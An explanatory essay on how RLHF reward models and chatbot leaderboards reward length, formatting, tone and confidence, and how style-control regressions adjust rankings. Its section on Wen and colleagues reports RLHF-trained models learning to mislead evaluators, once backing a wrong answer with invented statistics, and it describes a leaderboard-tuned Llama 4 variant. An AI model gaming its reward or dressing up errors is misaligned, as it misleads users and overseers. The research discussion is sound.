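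Accuracy would increase in the same way if the reward model could recognize accurate answers and the language model could produce them. But a language model that doesn't know a date can't supply it, though it can still add headings to its answer. If it writes five answers to a question and all five contain the wrong date, the one that looks best gets the highest reward.

Polish becomes a weaker sign of accuracy as it becomes more common. In an earlier example, 80% of answers were correct, and 60% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones were polished. A polished answer therefore had an 89% chance of being correct. If training multiplies the odds of polish by 10 and changes nothing else, 94% of the correct answers and 81% of the wrong ones will be polished. A polished answer will then have an 82% chance of being correct, barely higher than the 80% for all answers, so raters who learned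 to trust polish before the training will have little reason to trust it afterward.

### A more assertive model

Hosking and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they compared each model's average quality score with its average assertiveness rating in their experiment on tone. At the same level of quality, Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than the other models, and Cohere's Command 52B seemed the least assertive. Meta had trained Llama 2 with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data. Hosking and colleagues suspected that this had improved its answers but increased their assertiveness even more.

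The comparison is only suggestive, because the two models came from different companies and differed in size, original training text and later training. Llama 2 may have sounded assertive before any RLHF, but the experiment did not include a version from that stage. Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, although Command did not learn from its own new answers as Llama 2 did. The comparison is therefore between two ways of using human ratings and does not include a model trained without them. Hosking and colleagues called the evidence preliminary and suggested a test with equivalent base models.

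### Longer answers, higher rewards

Comparing one model before and after training avoids most of these problems. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for response length, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three sets of preferences. One set came from people who had compared WebGPT's answers, and another from users' votes on technical answers on Stack Exchange. The third, RLCD, contained artificial dialogues with automatically generated preferences.

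| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. To estimate the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group, which for WebGPT was hardly at all. Few of the trained model's answers were as short as the original model's, so the 2% is based on a small overlap in length. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the lengths overlapped more and the figure was 15%.

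The WebGPT reward model matched people's preferences on 61.5% of pairs, only about six percentage points better than always choosing the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues also tracked its predictions during training. It was unsure about most pairs, and when it was confident, it usually favored the longer answer. Most of its confident mistakes were on pairs where people had preferred the shorter one.

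Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded length alone, using the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L was a target such as 156 tokens. On the WebGPT questions, the resulting model beat the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models, which may have favored long answers. However, picking the longest of eight answers from the original model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on length, so the training had evidently improved something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggested that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers with more description. Some of the extra length was probably useful, but the study did not measure whether the answers were more accurate.

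### How little biased data it takes

Those datasets already contained a preference for length, but in *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) added a bias deliberately to see how much biased data it takes to bias a reward model. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from a set of preference data, then added pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted one always marked as better. They tested the resulting reward models on 200 other pairs for each kind of formatting, again identical in content. An unbiased reward model would score the formatted version higher about half the time.

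Without the added pairs, the reward model preferred lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5% of the time. When the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or at most about 500 pairs, these figures rose to 77.5% for lists and 88% for bold text. Even at 0.14%, or at most about 100 pairs, the model preferred lists 71.5% of the time.

The experiment's answer pairs were unusually easy to learn from. In ordinary ratings, the answer with a list also differs in content, and raters sometimes prefer the one without a list. A hundred real votes for answers with lists would therefore probably have a smaller effect. The experiment is better evidence that a reward model can learn a formatting preference from very few examples than that real datasets will always teach it one.

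Zhang and colleagues also used these reward models to train language models. One method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. In the basic version, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest became a training pair. All the resulting models used more bold text and lists than the original model, even when the reward model had never seen the planted pairs.

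Formatting increased more when the model kept writing new answers during training. After one round with 20,000 prompts, it used about as much formatting as a model trained in a single pass on 60,000 prompts. Further rounds added more. Each round starts with a model that formats more heavily than before, and the reward model again selects the most heavily formatted of its answers. PPO, the algorithm behind much of RLHF, also produced more formatting than single-pass DPO.

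### Do reward models want what people want?

A reward model's preference for lists isn't a fault if people like lists just as much. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared reward models' preferences with people's. GPT-4o rewrote answers to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote each result to remove the added feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference. Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, scored the same pairs.

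The reward models disagreed with the majority 39.4% of the time. That rate alone is not alarming, since Bai and colleagues' crowd raters disagreed with Anthropic's researchers about 37% of the time. But the reward models tended to choose responses with more of the five features, which people mildly disliked. Averaged over the features, having more of one correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and at −0.12 with people's.

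Reward models' preferences differed from people's only about 15% of the time for lists, because people liked lists too, but more than half the time for jargon and vagueness. The models' preference for jargon may have come partly from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, the answer with jargon was preferred 54.4% of the time when only one of the two contained any. Those answers may have been better for other reasons, and a reward model could have learned to reward the jargon instead. The rewritten pairs were meant to remove those other reasons, and people then tended to choose the plainer version.

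The people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the ones whose preferences had trained the reward models, so some of the gap may reflect different tastes. The study shows that reward models can overvalue surface cues even by the standards of ordinary raters. But none of the five features was a factual error, so the study does not show how much this reduces accuracy.

### More convincing, but no more accurate

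*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both how accurate a model's work was and how well people could judge its accuracy. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Wen and colleagues knew the right answer to each question and had a full set of tests for each program. To judge the model's work, they recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students, gave them three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and paid more for correct judgments.

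For the questions, they trained the model with two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on the judgments of people who had worked without a time limit. For the programs, they rewarded the model when its code passed the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Wrong outputs accepted as correct, before → after |
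|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, untimed judgments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed, but evaluators approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. When the reward came from untimed judgments, the evaluators did worse than chance.

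This is the strongest evidence here that training can make errors harder to notice. The evaluators were asked only to judge correctness, so they were not forgiving errors they had noticed because the style was good. They also did not try less hard, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

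The tasks were hard to check in the time allowed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read carefully in three minutes, and someone with an hour might have caught many of the errors. The models were also small, at about 7 billion parameters. The result for programs is the least certain of the three because it came from only ten evaluators and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

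### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Developers can also tune a model to win votes on a public leaderboard. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. In the launch announcement, Meta reported an LMArena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), this version ranked second, or fifth with the site's adjustment for style, but testers noticed that Maverick performed differently outside LMArena.

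LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) posted on his blog, LMArena called the model "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It also said that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy was not what it expected from model providers, and that it was updating its leaderboard rules.

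According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the one on the leaderboard was optimized for chat. LMArena had not specifically banned customized models, and the model's name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental". But there was no notice on the leaderboard that the score was for a different model from the one visitors could download.

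By April 12, the unmodified Maverick ranked 32nd on the leaderboard. Many models had similar scores, so the gap of 30 places overstates the difference. Willison (2025) also quoted a podcast interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported.

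The episode shows that a developer could rise many places in the rankings by training for voters' preferences. It does not show that the experimental version was less accurate than the released one, because the rankings are based on votes and do not measure accuracy.

### Can a different reward prevent this?

Wen and colleagues tested whether flawed ratings cause the problem by rewarding models for true correctness instead. Accuracy improved, and the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

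Even when a computer can check answers, a model can be rewarded for wrong ones if the check is too narrow. In the programming experiment, a program could pass the two simple tests and still not work, whereas the full set averaged 34 tests per problem. Many requests to a chatbot have no such tests.

Scoring several qualities separately may help with those requests. Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of GPT-4 judgments. In one set, GPT-4 chose the better answer, and the preferred answers were 36% longer on average than the rejected ones. In the other, it scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following, and the scores were averaged; the preferred answers were only 13% longer. The two sets used different prompts and answers, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference. One reward model based on several qualities showed almost no preference for lists (50.5%)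 but favored bold text 98% of the time.

Developers can also try to remove the bias from the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the worse answer had extra jargon, vagueness or another of the five features. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, mostly because of improvements on jargon and vagueness. But it rose slightly for lists and flattery, which the reward models had not favored more than people did, so the correction went too far.

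Once a cue is removed, the reward model can learn only from what else is in the ratings. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On the Stack Exchange data, the trained model's answers became shorter than the original model's, and LLM judges preferred them to answers from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time. But on the WebGPT data, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

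## How do leaderboards adjust for length, formatting and tone?

Leaderboard operators usually keep the votes as they are and adjust the calculation. They estimate how strongly votes correlate with length or formatting, then rank the models as if all the answers had the same style. Developers who train on ratings can instead change the data before training, as Singhal and colleagues did when they balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers.

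LMSYS introduced this adjustment on Chatbot Arena in August 2024 and called it style control. At the time, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. LMSYS acknowledged in *Does style matter?* that users were surprised that GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low.

### Adding style to the regression

Without style control, the Arena ranking is a logistic regression of votes on the identity of the models. For each vote, X is a list with one entry per model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right, and 0 for every other model. A second list, β, holds the models' strengths. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the left model's strength minus the right model's, so the Bradley-Terry model becomes

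P(left model wins) = σ(X·β)

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. LMSYS chooses β by minimizing that same loss, with models in place of individual answers, and weights the votes because some models appear more often than others. Multiplying a strength by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points.

Style control adds a list Z, which describes how the two answers differ in style, and a list of style coefficients, γ:

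P(left model wins) = σ(X·β + Z·γ)

LMSYS estimates the model strengths, β, and the style coefficients, γ, together from the same votes. The style coefficients are the same for every model, and the style-controlled ranking uses only β.

The regression can separate strength from style because the same model doesn't always write the longer answer. Suppose model A wins 66% of the votes against model B when A's answer is longer and 54% when it is shorter. The only style feature is 1 when A's answer is longer and −1 when B's is. A's log-odds of winning are then 0.66 and 0.16. Their average, 0.41, is A's lead in strength, which is about 72 Elo points. Half their difference, 0.25, is the style coefficient.

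If A writes the longer answer in 80% of these battles, it wins 63.6% of all votes, and the ordinary ranking puts it 97 points ahead. Style control removes the 25 points that A gained by writing the longer answer more often.

The adjustment depends only on differences between the two answers, so a model is not penalized for writing long answers if its opponents' answers are just as long. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which applies the method to the Arena-Hard benchmark, describes the aim as estimating what the preference would be "if everyone has the same style".

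### Measuring a difference in length

LMSYS chose four features: an answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

(A − B)/(A + B)

If one answer has 520 tokens and the other has 500, readers would hardly notice the difference, and the fraction is only 20/1,020, or about 0.02. If one has 40 tokens and the other has 20, the difference is still 20 tokens, but the fraction is 20/60, or about 0.33. The fraction depends only on the ratio of the two lengths, so an answer twice as long as the other always gives a fraction of about 0.33, and one ten times as long gives about 0.82.

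The formula works less well for headers, bold text and lists, because many answers have none. An answer with one header and an answer with twelve both score the maximum of 1 against an answer without headers.

Style control had a forerunner in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), by Yann Dubois and colleagues. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and Dubois and colleagues used a regression to correct for the judge's preference for long answers. According to LMSYS, they measure the difference in length as

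tanh((A − B)/s)

where s is the standard deviation of the difference across all comparisons, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If s is 200 tokens, the formula gives 0.10 both for 520 tokens against 500 and for 40 against 20. However, it also stops a few enormous answers from dominating the estimate, since a lead of 1,000 tokens counts for almost exactly as much as a lead of 2,000.

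### What a longer answer is worth

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with only the markdown features, and with length alone:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If two models are equally strong, X·β is zero, so an answer that leads by one unit of length, with no difference in markdown, has a win probability of σ(0.249), or about 56%. This advantage is 0.249 × 174, or about 43 Elo points. A one-unit lead adds about 5 points for lists, 4 for headers and 3 for bold text. An answer that led by one unit on all four features would win about 58% of the votes.

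These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how large a unit is. LMSYS's formula applies "normalize" to the fraction but does not define the term. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which follows Arena's method on its own voting site, describes the features as standardized, meaning that one unit is one standard deviation of the fraction across all battles. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) describes Arena's method the same way.

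The announcement doesn't give the standard deviation. If it were 0.3, one unit would be the gap between a 325-token answer and a 175-token answer. A 40-token answer would then gain 48 points over a 20-token answer, while a 520-token answer would gain about 3 points over a 500-token answer. The most that length could add would be about 144 points. Without standardization, that limit would be 43 points, because one unit would be the largest gap possible.

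Length and markdown are hard to separate because long answers tend to have more markdown. When LMSYS left length out, the three markdown coefficients added up to 0.211. Including length reduced that sum to 0.074, so about two-thirds of the apparent preference for formatting was associated with length. Adding markdown reduced the length coefficient only from 0.267 to 0.249, and LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant style factor.

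### Which models moved

The style coefficients look small, but many models had similar scores, so the adjustment changed the ranking considerably:

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
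| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

After LMSYS adjusted for both length and markdown, the five models that had shared sixth place ranged from fourth to eighteenth. Grok-2-mini fell 12 places, and either adjustment alone caused most of that fall. Claude 3 Opus rose mainly because of the markdown adjustment. It reached eighth place when LMSYS adjusted only for markdown, but tenth when LMSYS also adjusted for length, because the markdown coefficients are much larger when the regression leaves out length.

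The changes were also large for hard prompts, a category in which LMSYS ranks models separately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh. GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th and Grok-2-mini from fifth to 13th.

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and it moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts. This mismatch may be partly because the 2024 leaderboard allowed ties. Llama stayed in sixth place while three of the models that had shared it fell behind. Arena has since given every model its own rank, along with the range of ranks it could have given the uncertainty in the scores.

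### Does a cheerful tone win votes?

In April 2025, the site's researchers extended the method to tone and emojis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues). They had noticed that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones and wanted to know whether this helped them in the rankings. They counted the emojis in each answer and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rate the tone of each chatbot's side of the conversation on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They told Gemini to ignore the user's messages and judge only the chatbot's style, so a friendly answer about a sad subject could still count as positive.

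The new features entered the regression alongside the original four:

| Feature | All features | Tone and emojis only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emojis | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

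Voters favored positive answers, but much less than they favored long ones. Emojis made almost no difference once the regression included tone. The coefficient for very positive answers fell by about a third when the regression included length and formatting, so part of the apparent advantage of a positive tone was associated with those features.

Tone appears to matter more in the direct comparisons, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 98 Elo points. In the regression, changing a neutral answer to a very positive one would add only about 9 points if the tone labels were coded as zeros and ones. Chen and colleagues did not say how they scaled the labels. Standardizing them would raise this figure, but probably not close to 98.

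Most of the gap between the two estimates probably comes from differences between the models. The 64% includes every battle between a very positive and a neutral answer, whichever models wrote them. If newer models are more capable and also write more cheerful answers, those answers will often win for reasons other than tone. The regression controls for both model strength and answer length.

Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative. This matters for accuracy because the instructions defined neutral as "calm, factual, straightforward, objective, minimal emotion". Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggested that very negative answers won partly because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer a model that complies to one that declines.

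Some negative labels also depend on what an answer says. In one sample that LMArena posted, a user asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot correctly replied that this had never happened and that the question was nonsense, but the reply was labeled very negative. A model that often corrects false assumptions could therefore look more negative than one that goes along with them.

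The labels also don't measure assertiveness. A hedged answer and an authoritative one can both be labeled neutral, so neither version of the regression adjusts for the confident wording that Hosking and colleagues studied.

With all the features included, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered on the site fell in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose.

### Length and loading time on SEAL Showdown

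In September 2025, the data-labeling company Scale AI launched SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load. People chat with a model of their choice and are sometimes invited to compare its next response with another model's. They can skip the comparison before seeing either response. If they accept, the models' names stay hidden until they choose the left response, the right one, "both good" or "both bad".

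Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that a response 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won the vote 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. The remaining 13% or so were ties, assuming the left and right positions made no difference. If a tie counts as half a win, the longer response scores 73.5%, equivalent to a lead of about 177 Elo points.

A gap of 2,000 tokens is large, roughly 1,500 English words. The percentages also don't account for which models wrote the responses, so the longer ones may have won partly because stronger models wrote them.

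Scale AI's regression includes the differences between the two responses in token count, number of markdown elements, and loading time. It uses the raw difference in token count, whereas Arena divides the length difference by the sum of the two lengths. Another term accounts for any advantage or disadvantage of the model that was already in the conversation, and a constant accounts for any general preference for one side of the screen.

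Users tended to prefer responses that were longer, more heavily formatted and slower to load. Scale AI doubted that anyone enjoys waiting and suggested that users may unconsciously take a long wait to mean the model is thinking harder. It also acknowledged that something it had not measured might explain the correlation. Loading time is an unusual surface cue because it isn't part of the response itself.

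The three adjustments often moved models in different directions:

| Model | No adjustment | Loading time only | Length only | Markdown only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
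| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

Google's two Gemini models wrote the longest responses and lost the most from the length adjustment. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped from fifth to tenth when Scale AI adjusted only for length, but rose to third when it adjusted only for loading time. With all three adjustments, it ranked eighth.

The version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons at length before answering fell from second place to seventh after an adjustment for loading time alone. That penalty may be partly unfair, because some of the extra time probably improved the answers. Scale AI compared Claude models with and without this extended reasoning and found that the reasoning versions did better on difficult prompts. But difficult prompts were too rare to affect the overall ranking much.

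Scale AI ranked models using unmodified API responses, and those from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often lacked markdown. The chat application displayed other models' markdown as headings and lists, so the two OpenAI models' responses looked plainer. Adjusting for markdown alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth, but also adjusting for length and loading time canceled out the gain.

### Do other voters have the same preferences?

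Arena's coefficients describe its own voters and the models they compared. Huang and colleagues estimated new ones from votes on a very different set of models. They had ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each train a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model. Visitors to the COLM conference in October 2026 and people online then compared the chatbots. Each agent later received the votes on its own chatbot and trained it further for a second round of voting.

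| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Huang and colleagues, first round | Huang and colleagues, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Some of these differences are due to chance. The first round had only 795 usable votes, and its 95% interval for length, −0.036 to 0.370, includes Arena's estimate. The result for lists is firmer because the intervals from both rounds lie above Arena's 0.031. Using Arena's 2024 coefficients would therefore have removed too little of the advantage associated with lists. Huang and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for each round.

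Huang and colleagues also report scores, which show the size of the adjustment better than ranks do. In the first round, NVIDIA's own version of the chatbot led the version trained by GPT-6 Astra by 21 points, 1,182 to 1,161. With style control, the two scored 1,094 and 1,095. The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which often gave very short answers, gained 91 points but stayed in last place. Among the ten agents' chatbots, the gap between first and last shrank from 365 points to 208.

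In a much larger comparison, Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed 137,293 French-language votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, counting only votes in which one answer won outright. When they adjusted for formatting alone, bold text had the strongest association with winning. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 30 Elo points. Headers, lists and emojis had smaller associations, and code blocks had no detectable association.

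Adjusting for formatting moved some models many places in the ranking. Mistral's mistral-large-2512 fell from third to 24th and its mistral-small-2603 from ninth to 33rd, while OpenAI's gpt-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. But the adjusted and unadjusted scores of the 116 models had a correlation of 0.985.

Zilinskas and colleagues then added controls for length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, which reduced the advantage of bold text to 11% higher odds, or about 18 points. Varied vocabulary had a larger advantage, with 17% higher odds per standard deviation. They measured variety as the share of different words within each stretch of 50 words, so that long answers would not score lower just because they repeat more words.

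With all 13 features included, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. A "style-controlled" ranking therefore depends on which features are chosen to count as style. Arena's default adjustment would not remove an advantage that comes from vocabulary.

### Arena's default and its later corrections

According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, when the site relaunched as LMArena. Until then, visitors had to select it. A model's main score on the text leaderboard now estimates how it would do if its answers matched its opponents' in length and formatting, rather than how often people chose it.

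Arena appears to have kept its original four style features. Chen and colleagues had planned to add tone to every category of the leaderboard. But LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* released 140,000 conversations in July 2025 with only markdown and token counts as the data for style control. Huang and colleagues also used the original four features when they followed Arena's method in October 2026. LMArena found that its style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time.

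Arena doesn't adjust for style by default on every leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because style affected votes on search answers differently. Arena said it would study those effects separately. Search answers also contain citations, which the four original style features don't count.

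The same regression can adjust for factors unrelated to style. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the public release of the code behind the leaderboards, treats style as one example of "contextual features", which can be anything known about a battle besides the names of the models. In May 2026, Arena used such features to correct two new biases.

Both came from a new way of collecting votes. Since March 2026, Arena had been turning 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly selected models. Arena found that people voting in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation.

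Arena added a feature for each bias. The corrected regression can be written as

P(left model wins) = σ(X·β + Z·γ + δD + κS)

where D is 1 if the battle began as a direct chat and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if only the left model comes from the same company as the earlier answers, −1 if only the right model does, and 0 in all other cases. D has the same value whichever models are competing, so its coefficient, δ, captures the advantage of being on the left. The other coefficient, κ, captures the advantage of sharing a company with the earlier answers. Arena applies the corrections to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, but the changelog does not give the size of either coefficient.

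The company correction probably affects the ranking more than the position correction. If Arena assigns sides at random, each model is on the left about half the time, so the advantage from position largely cancels out. The advantage from sharing a company with the earlier answers does not cancel out in the same way, because users choose which models to chat with. A company with a popular chatbot supplies more of the earlier answers, so its models would benefit more often.

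LMArena had seen signs of this in 2025. On the relaunched site, users could continue a conversation after voting, and the two new models received the winning answer as context. Gemini models generally did worse in these later votes than in the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results fell much less between the first and second votes when the earlier winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed, so the advantage may vary by company, but Arena's correction uses a single coefficient for all of them.

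## Does a style-adjusted ranking measure correctness?

Style control does not measure correctness, because the regression has no variable for whether an answer was true. If someone replaced every correct date in Arena's records with a wrong one of the same length and kept the votes unchanged, the adjusted scores would stay the same.

A style-adjusted ranking subtracts the effect of four style features but keeps everything else that influenced the vote, including real quality, the effects of errors that voters missed, and any other surface cues. LMSYS hoped that controlling for style would make the scores better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability". It introduced the method with a hypothetical pair of models, one that is terse but writes good code and factual, unbiased answers, and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery answers with excellent markdown.

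### Missed errors stay in the score

Suppose models A and B write answers of the same length with the same formatting. A is right on 90% of questions and B on 80%. Voters notice a wrong answer one time in five and vote against it. Otherwise they choose at random. A wins only 51% of the votes, a lead of about 7 Elo points. If voters noticed every error, A would win 55% and lead by about 35 points.

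Style control changes neither figure, because the two models' answers don't differ in style. Model A makes half as many errors as model B, but most of that advantage doesn't show up in the votes, so adjusting the votes for style can't recover it.

### A cue that isn't on the list

Now suppose that B always sounds assertive, A never does, and voters who notice no error choose the assertive answer 55% of the time. B wins about 54% of the votes and leads by about 26 points, although it is wrong twice as often. The style adjustment doesn't change this lead, because assertiveness is not one of the four features. The real effect could be worse, because crowd raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed more errors in authoritative answers, so B's tone might also make its mistakes harder to notice.

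Adding assertiveness to the regression would not necessarily solve the problem. Two explanations fit the votes between A and B equally well. Either B is 26 points stronger and tone has no effect, or A is 7 points stronger and B's tone adds 33 points. Their battles can't show which is correct because neither model's tone ever changes. The regression can estimate the effect of tone only from models that are assertive in some answers and not in others, and applying that estimate to B assumes that voters react to B's tone in the same way.

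The existing features may capture part of an omitted cue. If assertive answers tend to be longer, the length coefficient will include some of the effect of assertiveness. But the adjusted ranking would still credit a model for votes it won by sounding assertive in short answers, and it would penalize a model that writes long, hedged answers as if those answers were assertive.

### When length is part of the quality

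The adjustment can also remove credit a model has earned. Suppose models C and D are equally good except that C explains its reasoning more often. In 60% of their battles only C gives an explanation, in 20% only D does, and in the rest their answers are equally long and equally good. An explanation always makes an answer longer, and voters find it useful enough to choose the answer that has one 60% of the time. C therefore wins 54% of the votes and leads by about 28 points.

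Style control removes C's 28-point lead. C and D are tied when their answers are equally long, so the regression attributes C's whole advantage to length. Yet a user who wants explanations would be better off with C. If C had only padded its answers and voters liked padding, the votes and lengths would be the same, and removing the 28 points would make sense.

LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and warned of unobserved confounders, which are unmeasured factors that affect both an answer's style and its chance of winning. Its example was a chain-of-thought explanation, in which a model works through a reasoning question step by step. This makes the answer longer and may make it better. If working through the steps makes the final answer more likely to be right, adjusting for length could make the ranking a worse measure of accuracy.

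LMSYS said in 2024 that it looked forward to running randomized trials of length, markdown and other features to separate these effects. Such a trial would randomly show each voter either the long or the short version of an answer, or either the formatted or the plain one. Arena does not appear to have published one. Its changelog entries from April to October 2026 and the research posts it listed between November 2025 and October 2026 don't mention a randomized trial of style. *Judging the Judges* used the right design to compare markdown with plain prose, but only two people judged the 30 pairs.

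A randomized trial would give better estimates of how many votes are due to style. It would not show which answers were correct, so the adjusted score would still not measure correctness.

### The case for counting style

Some people would object to adjusting for style at all. Arena itself wrote in July 2026 that "rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", because a chatbot has to communicate well with people. A correct explanation is of little use to someone who can't follow it. The unadjusted score also describes the models people actually use, whereas the style-controlled score is hypothetical. Someone choosing a chatbot to help plan a birthday party may reasonably prefer the unadjusted ranking.

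One defense of preference rankings is that they don't have to measure accuracy, just as a restaurant guide doesn't have to measure nutrition. This is a good argument when voters know what they are choosing. A voter who sees that an answer has a wrong date, and still prefers it because it is easier to follow, has expressed a real preference. But that vote looks the same in the data as one from someone who preferred the answer because they mistakenly believed the date, and who would probably want to change their vote on learning the truth.

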